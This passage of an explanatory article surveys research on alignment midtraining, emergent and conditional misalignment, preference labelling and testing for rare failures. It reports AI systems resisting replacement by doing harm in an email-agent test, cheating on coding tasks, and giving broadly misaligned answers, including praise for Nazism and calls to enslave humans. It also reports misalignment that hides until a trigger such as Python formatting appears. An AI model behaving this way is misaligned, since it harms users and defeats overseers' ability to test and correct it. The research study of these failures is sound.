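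Models pretrained on documents about aligned AIs kept most of their advantage after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained every model on the Olmo 3 team's instruction data and then on preference pairs. With a prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen the documents. The couple of million fine-tuning examples did not close the gap, probably because the safety examples among them mostly concern harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. Adding 500 million tokens of the documents at the very end of base-model training worked nearly as well after fine-tuning as using ten times as many throughout.

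In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers got much less encouraging results with the same documents. They trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of them, then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train it in maths, code and reasoning, with no safety training. On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, documents about aligned AIs still helped a little. On tests of chat behaviour, documents about misaligned AIs usually helped as much as documents about aligned ones. On agentic tests, such as whether the model would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, neither kind made a significant difference on average.

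The chat results suggest that training on text about alignment helped regardless of how the AIs in the stories behaved. They also show that the benefit of a better starting point can fade when nothing later in training reinforces it. They don't refute Anthropic's findings, because Anthropic also used documents about the model's own principles and followed them with training on harmlessness.

### The same demonstrations, different values

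Demonstrations can all be correct and still leave a model's motives undetermined. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, for example, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on chats in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things, from favouring American ones, or from taste alone, and the chats don't show which.

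Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained the model on synthetic documents about a model spec, which is a developer's description of how a model should behave and why. One version of the spec explained the cheese preferences in the fine-tuning data by affordability, and another explained them by American values. Although the fine-tuning data was identical, the first model came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American views on economics and culture.

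They then used the method on a more serious problem. In the test, the model acted as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations, and some versions included the model's reasoning. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement.

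| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar rate of misbehaviour. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations did not include reasoning, and 10 times fewer when they did.

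That saving doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents that the researchers added in every case. If a demonstration averaged 500 tokens, 80,000 of them would total 40 million, so the total amount of training text may not have fallen. Replacing demonstrations with documents can still be worthwhile, because a language model can write the documents from a single spec. The scaling curves come from one training run per setting, so the exact multiples are uncertain. With many demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about equally well with or without the documents, but both versions approached zero misbehaviour, so a harder test might have separated them.

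The content of the spec also mattered. When the spec only listed rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule as a justification for doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12%. Both additions lowered the overall rate of misbehaviour, so the result doesn't show that a model needs explanations instead of rules.

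### How easily a few examples override the documents

In September 2026, Baines, Bostock and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. When they re-tested the published models, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 3% of the time with the documents and 48% with demonstrations alone, a gap as large as originally reported. The gap was small for Qwen3-32B (11% against 14%).

The cheese result was less reliable. For six models and both values, Baines and colleagues measured how much more the cheese demonstrations strengthened the value when they followed the documents. Seven of the twelve effects were positive, one of them only marginally, and the other five were indistinguishable from zero. In several cases, the documents alone made the model more pro-American and the cheese data added nothing. This is a rough check, because the researchers had to reconstruct part of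 the original method and ran each version only once.

Their main experiment used an invented world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. The AI could either follow a charter that shares work among qualified crews or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both policies lead to the same crew. When tested on assignments for which the policies lead to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

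Replacing 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. So few examples could outweigh 190 million tokens because the other 8,028 assignments were consistent with either policy. Only the 164 replacements bore on the choice between the two policies, so their share of the dataset badly understates their importance.

When asked about the charter, the altered model described and endorsed it about as often as the original did, so a developer who relied on interviews would have missed the change.

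The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another version, every demonstration followed the charter, but they covered only five of its seven rules. The models learned those five perfectly, while the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time after training on documents about them, compared with 19% without that training. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the team removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

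Fine-tuning on some rules could even weaken others. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called "Python 4", trained models on documents about it, and then fine-tuned them on up to 1,024 coding examples that used four of its rules. Use of four other rules, which the models had only read about, fell from 75% to 50% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 48% to 9% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. These are artificial settings, mostly with one training run each, and companies may have better methods, but they are good evidence that a model can know a rule and stop applying it because the examples never use it.

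### Narrow flaws with broad effects

The strongest evidence that a small dataset can change behaviour far beyond its subject is **emergent misalignment**, in which fine-tuning on flawed data for a narrow task makes a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss. After fine-tuning on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from none. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. The misaligned answers included praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans.

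The effect also appeared without code, after fine-tuning on number sequences, often containing numbers such as 666, that a model had produced when instructed to be evil. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model too, so it doesn't depend on earlier alignment training.

A few hundred examples can be enough to change a model's behaviour in situations they don't cover. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of the model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. A random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, had roughly the same effect, but a random 1% did not.

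The choice of examples mattered here as well. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence from gradients, much as LESS does. Training on the most influential 5% produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another selection of the same size produced them only 20% of the time. The most influential examples differed between models, so a developer can't rely on one model's scores to clean data for another.

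Mixing in good data raises the number of bad examples needed to cause misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports experiments that kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Misalignment appeared in tests when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. So about 300 bad examples that may be enough on their own may have no visible effect when mixed with 5,700 good ones. This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different models. At 5% bad data, an internal feature associated with a toxic character was already more active, although no test showed misalignment yet.

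Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is across models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and that stopping training early usually avoids it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Paulo and colleagues found it in every model they tested, including small ones, so the training data and the definition of misalignment probably affect how many models show it. Other work had suggested that a little good data can quickly reverse the misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for differences in response length.

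The cause is also unsettled, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) noted in November. One possible explanation, from Marks and colleagues, is that flawed examples bring out a bad character the model learned in pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence that the model's earlier state matters. The model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 22% to 52% of the variation in how aligned its later answers to different questions were. This fits the idea that a model falls back on what it learned earlier, but leaves about half or more of the variation unexplained.

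Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, replaced 5% of a standard mix of reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model outscored one trained on the standard mix with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3.

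In a narrower experiment, all the new conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including measures of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. This is better evidence of generalisation, because the training and the tests covered mostly different subjects. But 5% of a large company's training data could be a lot of examples, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred good conversations would change behaviour as much as a few hundred bad ones.

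### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that diluting flawed examples with good ones, or training on good ones afterwards, can make a model look safe while leaving some of the misalignment in place.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. The 20% that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned.

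The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models on the usual questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python text. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to use the Python format. Some misalignment of this kind remained even with 5% insecure code. The 25% threshold from OpenAI's experiments is therefore the share at which misalignment becomes visible on standard questions, and a lower share isn't necessarily safe.

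Flawed examples in real training data will often come from the same source and so share a format or subject. A model can then learn to behave badly only when those features are present, which lowers its training loss as much as behaving badly everywhere would.

Training on good examples afterwards worked much better than dilution. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, and with the Python format the rate was only 0.41%. At that rate, a tester who tried the format and drew 100 answers would still have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

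## What this means for spending human oversight

An oversight budget is the human time or trusted-model compute available to judge and correct a model's behaviour. A developer can spend it on labelling more response pairs, labelling them more carefully, choosing better pairs to label, writing down principles or testing the finished model. Labelling more pairs at random is usually the weakest option for a developer who already has thousands of ordinary comparisons. The best of the other options depends mainly on why the model still goes wrong and whether people can recognise when it does.

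### Choosing which answers to compare

In standard RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons before training starts. Many are wasted because the trained model no longer writes such answers or the reward model could have predicted the choice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., March 2026) tested a Google DeepMind algorithm that collects comparisons during training and picks those likely to be most informative.

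They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning. The algorithm works through 64 prompts at a time:

1. The current model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. A hundred small networks, attached to a shared reward model, each predict how likely a person is to prefer one answer in a pair to the other. They start from different random weights, so they disagree where the labels so far leave room for doubt.
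3. For each prompt, the algorithm picks the pair on which the hundred predictions vary most and asks for a judgement.
4. It updates the reward model and the small networks to fit the 64 new choices.
5. It updates the language model and moves on to the next 64 prompts.

The third step distinguishes an even split among people from a lack of knowledge. Suppose there were only four networks, and all of them gave 0.5 for one pair. They all predict an even split, so another person's choice would add little information. For a second pair they predict 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is again 0.5, but the variance is 0.125 instead of zero, and a person's choice would help to show which networks are wrong. In a real example, the prompt was to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative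 was "positive" and "Neutral".

In the fifth step, the training signal for an answer is its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half. Earlier versions of such online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the algorithm matched standard RLHF with 200,000. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction. Updating the model while collecting comparisons did much better than the standard method even when the pairs were random.

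A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human choices, supplied the comparisons in place of human labellers. The same reward model measured the results, so the experiment can't show whether the language model learned to exploit the reward model's flaws. The reward model also answered immediately, whereas people would have had to keep up with more than 300 rounds of 64 questions.

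The team also predicts that a million comparisons would match the win rate standard RLHF would reach with a billion. This prediction comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate and extending both curves. Training used 200,000 prompts, so the curve for standard RLHF extends about 5,000 times beyond the data.

### Why the square-root-log law allows this

These savings don't contradict the square-root-log law that Aouad and colleagues propose. Their theorem assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, while Google's algorithm picks each batch using what it learned from earlier ones.

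A knockout tournament shows how much it can matter to choose comparisons based on earlier results. Suppose a developer wants the best of many answers to one prompt, and the labels are always right. If the developer fixes 10,000 comparisons in advance, following the construction in the theorem's proof, they can rank 141 answers, the best of which is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above average. In a tournament, every comparison eliminates one answer, so 10,000 comparisons find the best of 10,001, which is typically 3.85 standard deviations above average. Comparing every pair of those answers would take about 50 million comparisons. The tournament breaks the theorem's assumption because the pairings in each round depend on which answers won the previous round.

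Google's algorithm can also use similarities between answers, which the theory leaves out. As the model learns to write more answers like the winners, later comparisons are between better answers.

The law also puts the savings in perspective, because when extra data adds little, matching even a small improvement in quality takes many times more labels. By the simple form of the law, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the limit on the reward by 11%, and going from a million to a billion raises it by 22%. A method that gets somewhat better answers from the same labels can therefore be credited with a tenfold or even thousandfold saving.

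### Questions worth asking and pairs worth training on

Picking the most uncertain pair can also be worse than picking at random. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt, used different rules to choose two of the answers, and had an LLM judge compare them in place of a person. Each rule produced a dataset, which was used to train an assistant with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in points.

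| Rule for choosing the pair | Assistant, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Probably good against probably bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a 32B model against a 0.6B model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DPO trains directly on the two answers, so it benefits from a clear difference in quality, as Ettinger and colleagues also found with Olmo 3. The reward model did about as well with uncertain pairs as with random ones, with a difference of less than 2 points, which the team treats as noise.

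This helps to explain why choosing uncertain pairs worked for Google. The best pairs to show people may not be the best to train on, and Google's algorithm showed people uncertain pairs but trained the language model partly on the answers that the updated reward model scored highest and lowest.

Melikidze and colleagues got better assistants from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either quality-gap rule than from 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset that the team had built without active selection. Much of the assistants' gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which also relies on an LLM judge. The rule that pairs a probably good answer with a probably bad one added 25.9 points on that benchmark but only 5.5 on grade-school maths. The method saves labels rather than compute, because thirty models have to answer every prompt.

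### Sending people the cases a model gets wrong

Another approach is to have a language model label everything and have people correct it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. The labels it strongly agreed with were mostly right. The team automatically reversed the labels it disagreed with most strongly, and had people label the pairs ranked next to these, where the reward model gave little support to GPT-4o's choice.

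The team then trained a new reward model on the human labels, repeating each one several times, and on only the GPT-4o labels that were most likely to be right. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the reward model labelled the whole dataset.

On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised label accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On the TL;DR summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The next table shows how often an LLM judge preferred models trained with DPO on the resulting labels over the starting model.

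| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Even when people label the right pairs, a few corrections can easily have little effect among a much larger set of machine labels. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the team neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful machine labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels.

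If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, as Pan and colleagues estimate, the accuracy on that dataset is surprisingly high. Either their estimate is far too high or the labels in this test were cleaner than the originals.

*ACT as Human* (2025) suggests basing the amount of human checking on the labeller's error rate. If a language model labels 85% of examples correctly, people should check at least the 15% that look most suspicious, plus some extra because the program that flags suspicious labels will miss some errors. In four of six datasets, checking an extra 10% nearly closed the remaining gap in performance. A developer first needs to measure the labeller's error rate, which takes some trusted labels.

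Human checks can also guide machine labelling, as they did for the Skywork reward models. For each human-checked pair, Liu and colleagues had language models label eight similar pairs if the current reward model got it wrong, but only one if the reward model got it right with 90% confidence.

Google Research reported the largest saving from expert labels, in a system that detects unsafe advertisements. Safety policies for advertisements keep changing, so developers must retrain the system often (thenote.app, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*). According to another summary with the same title, by joejoe1313 (2025), experts labelled 250 to 450 examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, over five or six rounds. These replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, and a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts improved by 55 to 65%.

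That is a reduction of a few hundredfold. The "10,000x" in the title refers to the largest reduction in production systems. The experiment changed both who labelled the examples and which examples they labelled, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Classifying advertisements under a written policy is also a much narrower task than training an assistant.

### Cheap labels or good ones

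Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the trade-off between label quality and quantity. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on yes-or-no language tasks, first with labels from a much smaller model and then with correct labels. They assigned notional prices of \$0.10 to each label from the smaller model and \$1 to each correct label.

| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
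|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 100% | 60% |
| \$65 | 100% | 70% |
| \$257 | 90% | 77% |
| \$1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| \$4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With \$65, a developer can buy 650 cheap labels or 65 good ones, and 65 good labels were too few to teach the model the task. At \$257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones. The cheap labels taught the model the task, and the good ones corrected some of the cheap labels' errors. A large budget bought enough good labels to teach the task on their own, so money spent on cheap ones was wasted.

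Larger models seem to need fewer good labels. On a version of MMLU, neither 256 nor 1,024 correct labels reliably brought out what Llama 3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service, though its earlier post-training may have made this easy. If the pattern holds, careful labeling becomes more worthwhile as base models improve.

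Mallen and Belrose also found that putting two examples in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy at the \$65 budget from 70% to 75%, even though both examples had cheap labels. Asking for correct labels for the examples the model was least certain about raised accuracy at \$257 from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Three votes or three pairs

People sometimes label the same pair several times and keep the majority's choice. Suppose each person is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three is wrong when two or all three are wrong:

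$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

Three votes therefore cut the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, but the same people could have labelled two more pairs in the time the extra votes took. By the rule for random noise, a label with error rate $e$ is worth about $(1-2e)^2$ of a clean one. With 30,000 judgements available, the options compare as follows.

| Plan | Pairs labelled | Error rate | Equivalent clean labels | Per judgement |
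|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 30,000 | 20% | 10,800 | 0.36 |
| Majority of three | 10,000 | 10.4% | 6,270 | 0.21 |
| Majority of five | 6,000 | 5.8% | 4,690 | 0.16 |

One vote per pair gives the most information, partly because a majority label treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. But under the square-root-log law, the difference between 10,800 and 6,270 clean labels changes the limit on the reward by only about 3%, so the choice matters little for a developer with this much data.

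If preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as judging it, for example because an expert has to write the prompts, three votes per pair become the better plan. More careful judgement can also be worth the extra time. A label with a 10% error rate is worth 0.64 of a clean one, so cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% justifies spending up to 1.8 times as long on each pair.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports spreading judgements out. It tried to predict how panels of annotators would label emotions in conversations. Spreading a fixed number of labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer in all 15 budget settings, and significantly so in 14. On one dataset, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 and the second by only 0.22. Repeated votes have other uses, such as finding the pairs on which people honestly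 disagree.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

Neither plan removes a mistake that annotators share. If 90% of them choose a confident wrong answer, as in the earlier example, a majority vote of three will be wrong 97% of the time. Extra votes then make the labels worse, and labeling more pairs reinforces the error.

Replacing the people with several language models doesn't solve this either, because the models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes are worth about

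$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. On the same three sets of questions, the corresponding figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8.

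Kohli counted a judgement as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 people, so a mistake that most of them shared would not be counted. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

Fixing a shared mistake takes a different kind of work, such as giving annotators better tools, asking an expert or writing a clearer instruction. An hour spent on a written principle can improve every label a language model then produces, and Kutasov and colleagues found that revising training responses against such principles was essential to their success. But a badly written principle also affects every label. Xu and colleagues guard against this by showing people a sample of the labels the reward model is most confident about, amounting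 to less than 0.1% of the data. If people disagree with those labels, the developer should rewrite the principles before paying for anything else.

### What it costs to rule out a rare failure

Small datasets make training cheaper, but they don't make testing cheaper. If a model fails in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring this chance below 5%:

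$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials, more than the number of comparisons Google's algorithm needed for training. For a model fine-tuned on LIMA's thousand examples, that is thirty test conversations per training example. Reading them at a minute each would take 500 hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. If the developer retrains the model to fix that failure, the count starts again because the earlier trials tested a different model.

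An automatic grader can do most of the reading, but it will miss some failures. If it catches a random 80% of them, the tester needs about 37,000 trials instead of 30,000. More trials won't reveal a kind of failure the grader never recognises. The trials also have to resemble real use, because a model that misbehaves only when asked for Python formatting can pass any number of tests that never ask for it.

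OpenAI tries to make its tests realistic by replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were around ten times as large.

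Even at this scale, OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million samples. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial tests to look for such failures. These tests can show that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it.

Statistical methods can extrapolate further by adding assumptions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny, and study how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They assume that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance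 of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The negative logarithm has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have about a 3% chance and the worst of 100,000 about 18%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts are useful as warnings but much weaker than guarantees. They depend on the ten riskiest test prompts and assume users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

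In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead search in stages. They sample prompts, keep the ones with the most extreme responses, look for similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but they tested it only on excessive length and repetition, which are easy to grade by degree. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

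### When people can't tell which answer is better

All these savings in labels depend on people being able to answer the questions. If they can only guess, more labels don't help. This problem could affect long proofs, large programs and research plans, where a serious flaw may take an expert days to find.

Active selection could run into this problem early, because the pairs a reward model is uncertain about may also be hard for people to judge. If choosing uncertain pairs raises the human error rate from 20% to 35%, each label is worth 0.09 of a clean one instead of 0.36. The chosen pairs would then have to be four times as informative to make up for the extra errors. Google's experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be, because its simulated judge didn't make more errors from fatigue or difficult material.

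One response is to make the question easier. Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI could explain its choice between answers and a person could check the explanation. In a related proposal called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments in which more persuasive debaters led to better decisions by a judge whom researchers had deliberately handicapped. The results are encouraging, but the questions had known answers, and we don't know whether debate would work as well on questions that no one can yet check.

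Another response is to train on imperfect labels and rely on what the model has already learned. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers fine-tune a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model can end up more accurate than its labels if it learns the intended task without copying all the mistakes. Researchers measure success as the share of the gap it closes between the weak model's score and the score it would get if trained on correct labels. If those scores are 84% and 94%, a strong model that reaches 89% after training on weak labels has closed half the gap.

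*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports better results from using the weak model's labels only where the strong model doesn't seem to know the answer. But the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the strong model still fails on difficult problems that the weak model can't judge, which are the problems developers most need help with.

Researchers still need trusted labels to find out whether any of this works. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for its bias can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. Researchers can get these labels by testing oversight methods on tasks where non-experts supervise the model and experts then check the results. On tasks that experts can't judge either, 30,000 trials without an observed failure wouldn't rule out failures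 that nobody could recognise.
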